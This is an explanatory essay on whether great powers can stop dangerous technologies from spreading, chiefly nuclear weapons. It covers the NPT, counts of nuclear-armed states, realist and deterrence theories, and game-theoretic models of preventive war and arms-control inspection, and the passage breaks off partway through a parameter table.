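# Can Great Powers Restrain the Spread of Dangerous Technologies? The Predictions of Anarchy and Deterrence Theories, and the Evidence

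## What it means to restrain a technology

Nuclear weapons are the best documented case of powerful states trying to keep a dangerous technology from spreading. The United States built the first ones in 1945, and its monopoly ended four years later when the Soviet Union built its own. Since then, both countries and several others have used treaties, export controls, promises of protection, sanctions and air strikes to stop more states from following. Chemical and biological weapons, missiles, drones and now advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same question of whether a few strong states can hold back a technology that others want, with no authority above them all.

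Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned of a world with as many as 25 nuclear states, according to History News Network. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted 31 countries that have at least explored a weapons programme since the late 1930s. Seventeen of them started one, and ten ended up with weapons they could deliver. Nine have them today, South Africa having dismantled its small arsenal. Jet engines, radar, microwave ovens and electronic computers also date from the 1940s, and all are now widespread; Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* treats the bomb as the only exception among the inventions of its time. Secrecy cannot explain this, because the knowledge leaked out early and countries as poor as Pakistan and North Korea built a bomb once they were determined enough.

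Scholars of international relations call this setting anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states that can enforce their agreements or protect them, rather than chaos. A firm can sue a supplier that breaks a contract, but a state whose neighbour breaks a treaty has to rely on its own strength, its allies, and whatever the members of the UN Security Council can agree on.

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening penalties that outweigh its benefits. States often want nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and outside powers try to deter them from building any. Proliferation is the spread of a weapon or technology to states or groups that did not have it. Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear* refers only to nations, which is suitable for nuclear weapons, but groups also matter when the technology is drones or AI models.

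A great power is a state strong enough to project military force far from home and to shape what other states can do. The United States and the Soviet Union did the most to restrain the spread of nuclear weapons. *The Brittle Nuclear Order* (Perkovich 2017) uses a broader category of "major powers" that also includes Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan and even Iran, some of which have themselves been targets of restraint.

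A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses, as a plant that makes reactor fuel does. A state has latency if it could build a weapon quickly but has not done so. About two dozen countries keep some nuclear latency as a hedge, by Asterisk's count.

### Four results that go by one name

For judging great powers, restraint means any lasting effect that outside powers have on who gets a technology, how soon, or on what terms. This covers four different results, and a policy can achieve one but fail at another.

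The most obvious result of restraint is that fewer states hold the technology, but counting holders requires a rule. In Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which builds on Bleek's data, a state possesses nuclear weapons once it has an explosive device that it can deliver, even if it has never tested one. A state is "pursuing" them if it runs an active programme, even if it only wants to be able to build a bomb at short notice, and "considering" them if its leaders merely explore the idea. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet warheads on their soil after the Soviet Union broke up, but they do not count as holders because they never had operational control of them. Scholars draw these lines in different places, and Bleek wrote partly to narrow the disagreement. Harvard's Belfer Center lists 17 weapons programmes in its summary of Bleek's paper, while the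 James Martin Center, the co-publisher, lists 16 in its own.

Delaying the acquisition of a weapon is a separate achievement from preventing it. Perkovich writes that the nuclear order aims to prevent the spread of weapons "or at least slow" it, because proliferation is most dangerous when it happens faster than politics can adapt. A long delay may also outlast the leader or the rivalry that made the bomb attractive. A count of nuclear-armed states does not measure delay. If outside pressure held North Korea back by ten years, the count still includes North Korea, and nobody can observe when it would otherwise have tested.

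Outside powers that fail to stop a state from getting a weapon may still limit its testing or deployment. Israel is the clearest example of a state that keeps its weapons out of sight. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimate that Israel has about 90 warheads. They list no test, and they assume that Israel stores the warheads apart from their launchers. How much of this is due to foreign pressure is a separate question.

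Limits on deployment can conflict with limits on the number of holders. The United States has long offered to defend allies that forgo nuclear weapons, and it keeps an estimated 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly Britain. The bombs stay in American custody, so they don't add to the number of holders, but they put nuclear weapons in five countries that have none of their own. The two measures can also change independently. No state joined the nine that have nuclear weapons during 2025, yet Kristensen and Korda's estimate of deployed warheads worldwide rose from 3,912 to 4,012, mainly because they reassessed Russia's forces and partly because of new Chinese and Indian deployments. In February 2026 New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired with nothing to replace it.

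The last result is denial to non-state groups, above all terrorists. Deterrence works poorly against a group without territory because there is little to retaliate against, so states mostly guard material and break up plots. Perkovich thinks that great powers can keep cooperating on this even when they quarrel about everything else, and that it gets easier if fewer states have the bomb. Once a state has built an arsenal in defiance of everyone else, the other powers have an interest in that arsenal being well guarded. Helping to guard it would serve denial, but it might also teach the next candidate that the world eventually accepts new nuclear states.

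### Why fissile material is the bottleneck

Every nuclear explosive needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice, this is highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither occurs in nature in usable form. In an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter, Friederike Frieß and colleagues describe how each is produced.

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment plants, most of which use gas centrifuges, raise the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, while a weapon usually contains uranium enriched to more than 90 per cent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats uranium as directly usable in a weapon from 20 per cent, though some studies put the practical threshold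 nearer 10. Plutonium, the alternative to enriched uranium, forms in a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. It must then be separated chemically from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Plutonium from an ordinary power station's spent fuel works even in a first-generation bomb, though it is not what weapon designers prefer.

Outside powers have leverage because making a nuclear weapon takes specialised equipment as well as a design. A design is information and easy to copy, but an enrichment plant needs machines that suppliers can refuse to sell. If the machines get built anyway, inspectors can count them and aircraft can bomb them.

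Control over weapons material is far from complete, because civilian and military programmes share most of the steps needed to produce it. Natural uranium contains about 142 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent contains 19. A plant that makes fuel for power stations has therefore removed most of the unwanted atoms before anyone decides to build a weapon. Frieß and colleagues conclude that every state operating a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to produce material for weapons. They list significant enrichment plants in 14 states, not all of them running, and six of those states (Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands) have no nuclear weapons. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it held in Britain and France. North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, has an estimated 40 kilograms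 of plutonium and an unknown amount of enriched uranium. Scarce material can explain why building a bomb is slow and visible, but not why Japan hasn't built one.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The main legal instrument for controlling this material is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which the United States and the Soviet Union promoted together. States began signing it on 1 July 1968, and it took effect on 5 March 1970. According to Brookings' *Will Putin's invasion spur nuclear proliferation*, 191 countries have joined.

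The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in UNODA's official text, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it tests a device after that date.

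Under Article I, the five promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. Article III requires these other members to accept IAEA safeguards, a system of inspection and accounting, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It also bars every member from exporting nuclear material, or the special equipment for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. In return, Article IV confirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members that have the technology to share it. Article VI commits all parties, including the five, to negotiate "in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race.

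Articles I to III are the firmer half of this exchange, because they rule out specific acts and inspectors can check for some of them. Article VI is a promise to negotiate, without a deadline, and Perkovich calls disarmament the most contested part of the bargain. The access to civilian technology in Article IV gives states a reason to join, but the same technology can bring them closer to a weapon. A treaty that reduces the number of holders may therefore also increase the number of states with latency.

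Anarchy is clearest in Article X, which lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give its reasons to the other members and the Security Council, but it needs nobody's consent. The treaty also sets no penalty for violations. Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026), after Israeli and American attacks on the country's nuclear sites in June 2025 and early 2026. Article X also left the treaty's duration to be decided at a conference after 25 years, and on 11 May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

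### The nine holders

Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states are usually said to have acquired nuclear weapons when they first tested one. Israel has never acknowledged a test, and the *Asterisk* essay dates its first bomb to 1967. The warhead figures are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 and include retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| State | Year acquired | Warheads | Of which deployed | Position under the NPT |
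|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 | 1,770 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| Russia (then the Soviet Union) | 1949 | 5,420 | 1,796 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 120 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| France | 1960 | 370 | 280 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 34 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| Israel | 1967 (no acknowledged test) | 90 | 0 | Never joined |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 12 | Never joined |
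| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 0 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 0 | Joined, then violated it |

Test years are only a rough guide to when states got the bomb. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful, and Pakistan probably had a usable device about a decade before it tested. Still, the pace has clearly slowed. Five states got the bomb in the first two decades, four more (five with South Africa) in the next four decades, and none in the twenty years since.

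We can only infer whether great powers caused that slowdown, because nobody can observe how many states would have armed without them. Formal models show what rational states would do under stated conditions. They are good at exposing inconsistent explanations, but their results are only as sound as their assumptions about what governments want and know. Archives give better evidence of motive because they record what leaders told each other in private, though governments release them decades late and choose what to release. Attacks on nuclear programmes are few, and there is a selection effect because the attackers picked targets they thought they could hit, so the programmes attacked differ systematically from the rest. Arms control treaties have a similar selection effect, since states may sign mainly the limits they already meant to keep. Statistical studies can include every country,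 but with only ten acquisitions in some eighty years, recoding two or three cases may change the answer. Comparison with other weapons can show whether the nuclear experience is typical, but a nerve agent or a drone differs from a nuclear bomb in cost, usefulness and ease of manufacture as well as in how hard the great powers tried to stop it.

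## What theories of anarchy and deterrence predict

Theories that start from anarchy lead to different predictions about the spread of nuclear weapons. Some imply that any frightened state will want the bomb and that great powers can do little about it, while others imply that two hostile powers could work together to keep everyone else from getting it.

### Self-help and the case for a slow spread

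Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the general theory its standard form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States in anarchy rely on self-help, and a state that fails to match its rivals' better weapons puts itself at risk. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the theory to the bomb. The argument has five premises:

1. Under anarchy, each state must provide for its own security.
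2. Nuclear weapons let even a weak state punish an attacker severely without defeating it first, and a small force is enough.
3. An insecure state without a reliable protector therefore has a strong reason to want them.
4. Rulers are sensitive to costs, so the risk of losing a few cities makes them cautious, whatever their ideology or temperament.
5. The strongest way to talk such a state out of the bomb is a security guarantee, a promise to defend it, preferably backed by troops on its soil. Great powers can afford only so many of these.

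Waltz concluded that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons is better than a rapid one or none. He argued that great powers should decide case by case whether to press a country or quietly acquiesce. He thought the United States had "worried too much about and tried too hard to stop" the spread.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. To disarm a small nuclear state in one strike, an attacker must know how many warheads it has, where they all are, and that none will be moved or fired first. In 1962 American air commanders promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. A new nuclear state might deploy ten real warheads and ten dummies and leave others to guess how many are real. Waltz thought this would be enough, because the chance that a few warheads would survive deters an attack.

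The same reasoning led him to expect few preventive attacks, in which a state uses force now to stop a shift in power it expects later. Striking early is safe, but the victim can rebuild, so the attacker has to keep striking or occupy the country. If the attacker waits, the target might already have a bomb. When he wrote, only Israel had launched such an attack, against Iraq in June 1981, and he expected the raid to make Arab states more determined and more secretive.

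He lists seven motives for seeking nuclear weapons and expects four of them to produce most new nuclear states: doubt that a nuclear ally would retaliate, the lack of a nuclear ally against a nuclear-armed enemy, fear of an enemy's conventional forces, and the hope of escaping a ruinous conventional arms race. He expects prestige and conquest to matter much less.

More than forty countries could have built the bomb by 1981, according to an estimate by Joseph Nye that Waltz cites, but only about seven had. This is a problem for the theory that insecurity drives states to build nuclear weapons. Waltz replies that many countries feel fairly secure, and that others, such as South Korea, have found security through allies. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers measure a state's insecurity before looking at whether it built a bomb. Otherwise they can explain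 any state's abstention by assuming it felt safe. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) offers two explanations besides security: the domestic interests of scientists, soldiers and politicians, and norms about what a modern or respectable state does. If either is right, programmes should start and stop while the foreign threat stays the same.

### The organisational objection

Scott Sagan also challenged the fourth premise. Waltz reasons about what would be sensible for a state to do, but governments act through large organisations, which follow routines, pursue their own interests and have incomplete information. Sagan's *More Will Be Worse* sets out three requirements for stable deterrence: the first state to get the bomb must not attack its rival while the rival is still building one; both sides need forces that can survive a first strike; and nobody may launch a weapon by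 accident or without authority.

Sagan expects armed forces to endanger all three unless civilians control them firmly. On preventive war, for example, he argues that officers favour offensive and decisive operations, define victory in narrow military terms, and leave the post-war settlement to others. The argument that war is "better now than later" therefore appeals to them more than to civilians. He looks for these faults first in the United States, whose forces are professional and under strong civilian control. If they occur there, they should be worse in states where the army runs the government or fears it.

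Waltz had anticipated much of this. He wrote that soldiers may be more cautious than civilians because they dislike uncertainty, and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like. His example of an American official who called for preventive war, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews, was a civilian. Waltz also argued that new nuclear states have a strong incentive to guard their weapons, since a stray warhead could bring retaliation. He noted that every nuclear power went through a period when its forces were crude and its relations with rivals were at their worst, and that each kept control of its weapons.

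These replies show that states have good reasons to be careful, but they do not answer Sagan's doubt that a missile crew or an air force staff will act on those reasons. Sagan compares the Cold War to a walk across thin ice. The lack of a disaster so far helps Waltz only a little, because several decades could easily pass without one even if there were a small risk every year.

If Sagan is right, a great power should worry about every new arsenal, including an ally's, because an accident or a mutiny can happen in a friendly country as easily as in a hostile one.

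### The search for an edge

John Mearsheimer's offensive realism, set out in full in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), shares Waltz's starting point but reaches a harsher conclusion. It assumes that great powers always have some ability to hurt each other, can never be sure of each other's intentions, and want above all to survive. Mearsheimer infers that the safest position is to be much stronger than everyone else. He therefore expects states to keep looking for chances to gain power when the likely losses are acceptable, whereas Waltz expects them to stop once they have enough security. Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, describes the result as a limitless struggle.

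Offensive realism holds that great powers tolerate a nuclear stalemate while trying to escape it. *A Calculus of Power*, Gowan's review of Mearsheimer's book, reports Mearsheimer's view that America's overriding aim after 1945 was nuclear superiority. A power with that aim should oppose new arsenals that would narrow its lead. It should also distrust any joint effort with a rival to stop the spread, because the rival may cheat or, even if it complies, gain more from the arrangement. The theory allows for cooperation but predicts that it will be shallow and will end when the balance of advantage shifts.

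Mearsheimer's policy advice, however, has sometimes favored proliferation. Sagan cites him as believing that the world would be safer if Germany, Ukraine and Japan had nuclear weapons. This advice is compatible with his theory's prediction, since proliferation that makes the world more peaceful may still reduce the leading power's advantage. But a test of offensive realism has to use the theory's predictions of great-power behavior rather than Mearsheimer's policy preferences.

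Mearsheimer still argues that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete", most recently in a 2026 article on great-power competition since 1800, which India's World summarises in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*. He expects the United States, China and Russia to remain the only great powers for fifty years. He also admits that, according to his theory, Russia should be helping the United States to contain China, the stronger and closer power, but has sided with China instead. Since the theory is wrong about which side Russia would take, its forecasts about joint restraint deserve some caution.

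### When rivals can afford to cooperate

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) uses two simple games to examine why anyone cooperates at all if anarchy is so dangerous. In the Stag Hunt, hunters eat well if they work together, and they all prefer to. Fear alone can stop them, because each may chase a rabbit if he thinks the others will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates, so in a single round both cheat.

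Two great powers that could supply nuclear technology face a similar choice. Both may prefer a world in which neither sells, but each would rather make the sale and win the customer's friendship than have the other do so. In 1980 President Carter approved a shipment of nuclear fuel to India, although India refused to put all its facilities under safeguards. According to Waltz, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie was among those who thought the Soviet Union would supply the fuel if the United States refused.

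Jervis argues that cooperation becomes more likely as its rewards grow and the gains from cheating shrink. The fear of being exploited matters most. A large state that could survive a surprise attack can wait to see what others do, while a small or exposed one has to act on the first ambiguous sign. But no government can bind its successors, so a rival that is content today may not be in ten years.

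A further obstacle is the security dilemma, the situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its sea lanes open, and any navy strong enough for that could also blockade Germany. How severe the dilemma is depends on two things. One is whether attacking is easier than defending. The other is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Jervis combines them into four possible worlds:

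| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell offensive arms from defensive ones** | The worst case. Arms races are likely, and in a crisis each side wants to strike first. | The dilemma is milder. Each side can be fairly secure without matching every increase. |
| **States can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and aggressors give warning, but attacks may still succeed. | The safest case. States can protect themselves without frightening anyone. |

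The right-hand column also covers nuclear deterrence. No state can block a large nuclear attack, but if each side can retaliate after being hit, attacking is as pointless as it would be against a perfect defence. Missiles on submarines suit this kind of deterrence better than accurate land-based missiles with several warheads each. Submarine missiles are hard to find, and in 1978 they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, so one side could add more without threatening the other side's missiles. The land-based missiles can destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, which gives both sides a reason to fire first.

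On this view, arms control between rivals is most likely to work when it limits weapons that both sides recognise as offensive, and when neither can build such weapons quickly or in secret. One of Jervis's few examples is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. These sound defensive, but a state that could shield its own cities would be freer to attack. Jervis thinks such treaties are rare either because states don't always want others to be secure or because they struggle to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

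Jervis wrote about rivals limiting their own arms, which differs from limiting the arms of third states. A small arsenal that can only retaliate looks defensive to its neighbors, but less so to a power that has promised to defend distant countries and may need to send forces there. Jervis observes that a world power can inevitably harm many states more than they can harm it. A new nuclear arsenal reduces that advantage even if its owner has no aggressive plans.

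### Repetition and the value of being watched

Jervis briefly makes the point that the Prisoner's Dilemma changes when the same players meet again and again, and Robert Axelrod and Kenneth Oye developed it. For *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs to play the game repeatedly against each other. The winner, "tit for tat", cooperated in the first round and then copied the other player's last move.

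In Axelrod's tournament, each side earned 3 points a round when both cooperated and 1 when both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheat earned 5 and the other side nothing. Suppose each side cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. Cooperating forever is then worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is worth at least as much as cheating when δ is ½ or more, so players who care enough about the future can keep a bargain that nobody enforces.

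If a cheat goes unnoticed for *k* rounds, the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ ½. If detection takes three rounds, δ has to be at least 0.79 instead of 0.5. Slow detection can therefore ruin an agreement that both sides want, even if their interests and patience stay the same.

Oye's *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) lists three conditions that help states cooperate: favourable payoffs, a long "shadow of the future", and a small number of players. Two superpowers policing the rest of the world meet the last condition much better than a dozen exporters do, because each knows whom to blame if the policing fails and neither can leave it to someone else.

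Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain, since endless mutual cheating is also a stable outcome of the same game. The model fits export licences and inspections better than one-time transfers. Licences and inspections come up every year, so a power that breaks the rules in one round can be punished in the next. But if one supplier secretly gives a state everything it needs for a bomb in a single deal, punishing the supplier later will not take the weapon away.

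### Why Washington worked so hard against the bomb

Waltz, Jervis and others belong to the nuclear-revolution school. Rovner's *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?* traces the school's central idea to the strategist Bernard Brodie, who argued in 1946 that nuclear weapons were too destructive to use. If the weapons are useful for deterrence and almost nothing else, the strongest state should not much mind when other states acquire them, especially when those states are its friends.

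The historian Francis Gavin points out that the United States cared a great deal about the spread of nuclear weapons. Gavin (2015) uses the term "strategies of inhibition", also the title of his paper, for everything Washington did to slow, halt or reverse that spread and to limit the damage when those efforts failed. The tools included treaties, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action, applied "to friend and foe alike". Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, also find that the United States coerced allies as well as adversaries. When a state got the bomb anyway, Washington tried to keep the arsenal small or hidden.

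American opposition to the spread of nuclear weapons does not prove Waltz's 1981 advice wrong, because a government can ignore good advice. He knew that Washington opposed the spread, and argued that it regularly put other interests first, as when it offered Pakistan military aid after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He also supplied one motive for opposition when he wrote that the Soviet Union would rather have non-nuclear neighbours, even friendly ones, because friendliness and hostility are "transient qualities". But his general theory holds that competition pushes states towards sensible behaviour, and it does not easily explain why the most powerful state in the system would oppose the spread for more than seventy years, under presidents of both parties, if that was a mistake.

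Gavin's own explanation is that American leaders wanted protection from nuclear attack and freedom to act abroad. In *Rethinking the Bomb*, Gavin (2019) argues that the United States faced almost no risk of invasion, so a small arsenal would have been enough for its own defence. But it had also promised to defend distant allies, partly to keep them from building bombs. To make that promise believable, it had to seem willing to use nuclear weapons first, even over places as exposed as West Berlin. That required weapons accurate enough to hit Soviet forces, a capability well beyond what simple retaliation requires. The effort to keep allies non-nuclear therefore helped to drive the American build-up. Washington also often worked with Moscow against its allies' wishes.

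Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, thinks that newer research on American pressure has badly weakened the usual view of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain. If the bargain holds the treaty together, broken promises about disarmament should eventually drive members out, whereas a treaty held together by pressure and guarantees can survive them as long as the great powers keep up the effort.

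### Reach or friendship

Gavin's explanation concerns one country, but Matthew Kroenig offered a general version, known as power-projection theory, in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) and *Force or Friendship?* (2014). When a country gets the bomb, a state that could send conventional forces into it can no longer easily invade or threaten to, and may be dragged into a nuclear crisis in a region where it has interests. This holds even if the two are friends, because a power's influence over its friends also depends partly on its military strength. A state that cannot send forces there loses little, and may even help with the nuclear programme if the new arsenal would constrain a stronger rival.

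The competing explanation is that great powers oppose nuclear weapons for their enemies but tolerate them for their friends. This simpler explanation fits some cases well. The United States helped Britain to acquire and maintain its nuclear forces but opposed the French programme, and Waltz attributed the difference to a special relationship with Britain and distrust of France.

Most cases cannot show whether Kroenig's theory or the friendship theory is right, because great powers often have both the means and the motive to threaten their enemies. The theories make different predictions in two kinds of case. If a close friend within a great power's military reach seeks the bomb, Kroenig predicts that the great power will oppose it, while the friendship theory predicts that it will tolerate it. If an enemy beyond that reach seeks the bomb, Kroenig predicts little effort to stop it, while the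 friendship theory predicts a lot. Early Soviet help to China's nuclear programme is hard for Kroenig's theory to explain, since the two countries shared a long border. The theory fits this case only if Moscow believed that it could not use force effectively against so large a neighbour. Because "reach" leaves that much room for judgement, researchers need to define it before they look at what the great power did.

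### What anarchy leaves open

Anarchy alone can support opposite predictions about what the great powers will do when a medium-sized state begins work on a bomb. They might attack because nobody else will protect them from what it might do later, or leave it alone because nobody will protect them from the consequences of attacking. Rivals may refuse to enforce limits together because neither can trust the other. Or they may collude, jointly enforcing limits on third states, including each other's allies, because neither can stop the spread alone. An ISSF review describes research by Coe and Vaynman in which fear of exploitation is one reason for collusion, since joint enforcement assures each superpower that the other isn't arming its own allies.

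Anarchy was present throughout the nuclear age, so it cannot explain why powers attacked some programmes and tolerated others. The theories' predictions depend on other conditions. Neighbours can tolerate a new arsenal that can be used only to retaliate, but they have a reason to act early if it is vulnerable or its owner could use it to cover an invasion. A bargain between great powers may last if they can detect a secret programme or a forbidden sale within months, but it probably won't if detection takes years. Relative power determines which states would lose freedom of action if the technology spread, and which can make believable threats or guarantees. Waltz thought there was a "slight chance" of stopping the spread completely, and only if both superpowers tried constantly. With three great powers, each has more opportunity to leave the effort to the others.

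The table lists what each theory predicts and what would count against it. A single contrary case would weaken most of these predictions but not refute them.

| Subject | Theory | Prediction | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for the weapon | Self-help | Insecure states with no reliable protector seek the bomb | Many such states have the means and never start |
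| Demand for the weapon | Domestic politics and norms | Programmes start and stop while foreign threats stay the same | Programmes follow foreign threats closely, whoever governs |
| Joint enforcement by rivals | Offensive realism | Rivals cooperate briefly if at all, and each shields its own allies | Rivals restrain their own allies for decades at each other's request |
| Joint enforcement by rivals | Repeated play | Cooperation lasts where few powers are involved and cheating comes to light quickly | Cooperation lasts just as well where cheating stays hidden for years |
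| Treatment of allies | Friendship | Great powers tolerate or help their friends' programmes | Great powers threaten close friends to make them stop |
| Treatment of allies | Power projection | Great powers oppose the bomb wherever they could use force, among friends as well as enemies | Great powers help states within their reach, or work equally hard against those beyond it |
| Use of force | Self-help and deterrence | Preventive attacks are rare, settle little, and cease once the target may have a bomb | One strike ends a programme for good, or a power attacks a state that may already have warheads |
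| Use of force | Organisation theory | Officers favour preventive war more than civilians do, and weak civilian control makes attacks likelier | Officers are as cautious as civilians, or civilian control makes no difference |
| Treaty survival | Offensive realism | A limit lasts until a strong party would gain by leaving | Strong parties keep a limit long after it has begun to cost them an advantage |
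| Treaty survival | Security dilemma | Limits last where defence is easier and states can identify offensive arms | Limits last equally well where attack is easier and the arms look alike |

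## Formal models of attack, inspection and joint enforcement

Most of these predictions depend on quantities that the theories leave vague, such as how much a new weapon shifts power and how soon other states would notice a secret programme. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes theorists specify those quantities and work out what follows. The models below treat each state as a single rational player that knows what it wants, and they show that several popular explanations don't make sense.

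### Fighting now or conceding later

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 in each of two periods. If they fought now, the stronger state would get 60, the weaker would get 20, and the war would destroy the other 20. The weaker state settles for 20 because it would get no more by fighting. But if the weaker state builds a bomb before the second period, it could then get 55 from a war. The stronger state would have to concede 55 to keep the peace, 35 more than before. If it values the second period at 0.9 of the first, the extra concession is equivalent to losing 31.5 now. It would lose only 20 by attacking now and ending the bomb programme, so it attacks.

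Both states would do better if the weaker one stayed unarmed and received 25 in each period, because the stronger would keep 75 and avoid the war. But nothing prevents the weaker state from taking the 25 and building the bomb anyway. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself not to. The stronger state's choice also depends on the size of the shift in power. If the bomb would raise the weaker state's war payoff only to 40, the later concession would amount to 18 in today's terms, and the stronger state would tolerate the bomb.

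*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) identified a gap in this account of preventive war. Nobody can deter a rival's economy from growing, but building a bomb is a decision that threats can influence. If the stronger state could see every programme as it began, it would attack every time. The weaker state would pay for a programme and gain nothing, so it would never start one, and there would be neither a bomb nor a war. Explaining a preventive war therefore requires both a large shift in power and an attacker who is unsure whether the other side is arming.

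Suppose the programme costs the weaker state 10 and a bomb is worth 31.5 to it. If the stronger state notices the programme and attacks, the weaker state loses the 10 and gains nothing. Under the condition in Debs and Monteiro's appendix, the weaker state will try to build a bomb only if its chance of escaping notice is above 10/31.5, or about 32 per cent. Above that level, it may hope to finish the bomb before the stronger state notices. The stronger state knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. An attack can therefore be a rational gamble even if the target turns out to have had no programme, and the mistake does not prove that the attacker was careless or lying.

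The peaceful result also requires an attack that works. If bombing had only an even chance of stopping the programme, its expected benefit would be 15.75, less than its cost of 20. The stronger state would then tolerate even a programme it could see, so the weaker state would have no reason to hide it. Waltz's doubt that air strikes settle anything therefore counts against the threat of attack as a deterrent, as well as against attacking.

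### How long to wait

A nuclear programme takes years, so a state that might attack it also has to choose when to do so. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) divides a programme into two stages, which one can think of as producing fissile material and then making a weapon from it. Progress through each stage depends partly on chance, and the potential attacker only sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached.

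Attacking at the first sign of a programme is wasteful, since the programme may stay stuck for years and peace is valuable in the meantime. If a second-stage programme is worth attacking at all, the watcher's best plan is to wait until it learns that the programme has reached the second stage, or until so much time has passed without news that waiting longer is too risky.

How suspicion grows during a silence depends on which stage is harder. Suppose a programme has a 30 per cent chance each year of completing the first stage, and then a 10 per cent chance each year of completing the second. By Bas and Coe's formula, the watcher should be 28 per cent sure that the programme has reached the second stage after one silent year, 60 per cent sure after three and 94 per cent sure after ten. If the yearly chance of completing the second stage is 50 per cent instead, the estimate never rises above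 43 per cent, because a programme that had reached that stage would probably have produced a bomb by then. A watcher that attacks once it is 60 per cent sure would therefore attack after three years in the first case, but never in the second without hard evidence.

The same two states, with the same interests, can therefore end up with a bomb that surprises everyone, a crisis that fades when new intelligence arrives, or a war against a programme that had made no progress. Bas and Coe argue that most of the historical cases can be explained by how far programmes had progressed and by intelligence estimates of that progress. If they are right, luck may be part of the reason one programme was attacked and another wasn't, and analysts should be cautious about attributing the difference to resolve, ideology or alliance.

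They also imply that slowing a programme down, or watching it more closely, may make a bomb more likely. A power that expects slow progress, or expects good intelligence soon, may put off an attack, and the programme may succeed while that power waits. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* adds sabotage and missile defence to the measures that could backfire, and reports the researchers' advice to judge each policy by its effect on each potential proliferator. The model shows that this can happen, not that it usually does.

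### A deal checked only by spies

Arming is expensive for everybody. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) puts world military spending in 2016 at about 2.2 per cent of output. Two states that can foresee the outcome of an arms race could agree on that outcome and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that they fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, because a state that wants to show it is complying can let others inspect it.

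In their model, state A monitors state B, which may arm. In each period they divide something worth 1. A either makes B an offer or takes a costly action against it, which could be an invasion, a limited strike, an attempted coup, sanctions or a build-up of A's own forces. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to spend money on trying to arm. An attempt may succeed at once, in which case both states know. If it fails, A may not detect the attempt.

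| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight that each state gives to the next period relative to this one | 0.9 |
| k | Cost to B of trying to arm for one period | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that the attempt succeeds in that period | 0.1, then 0.2 |
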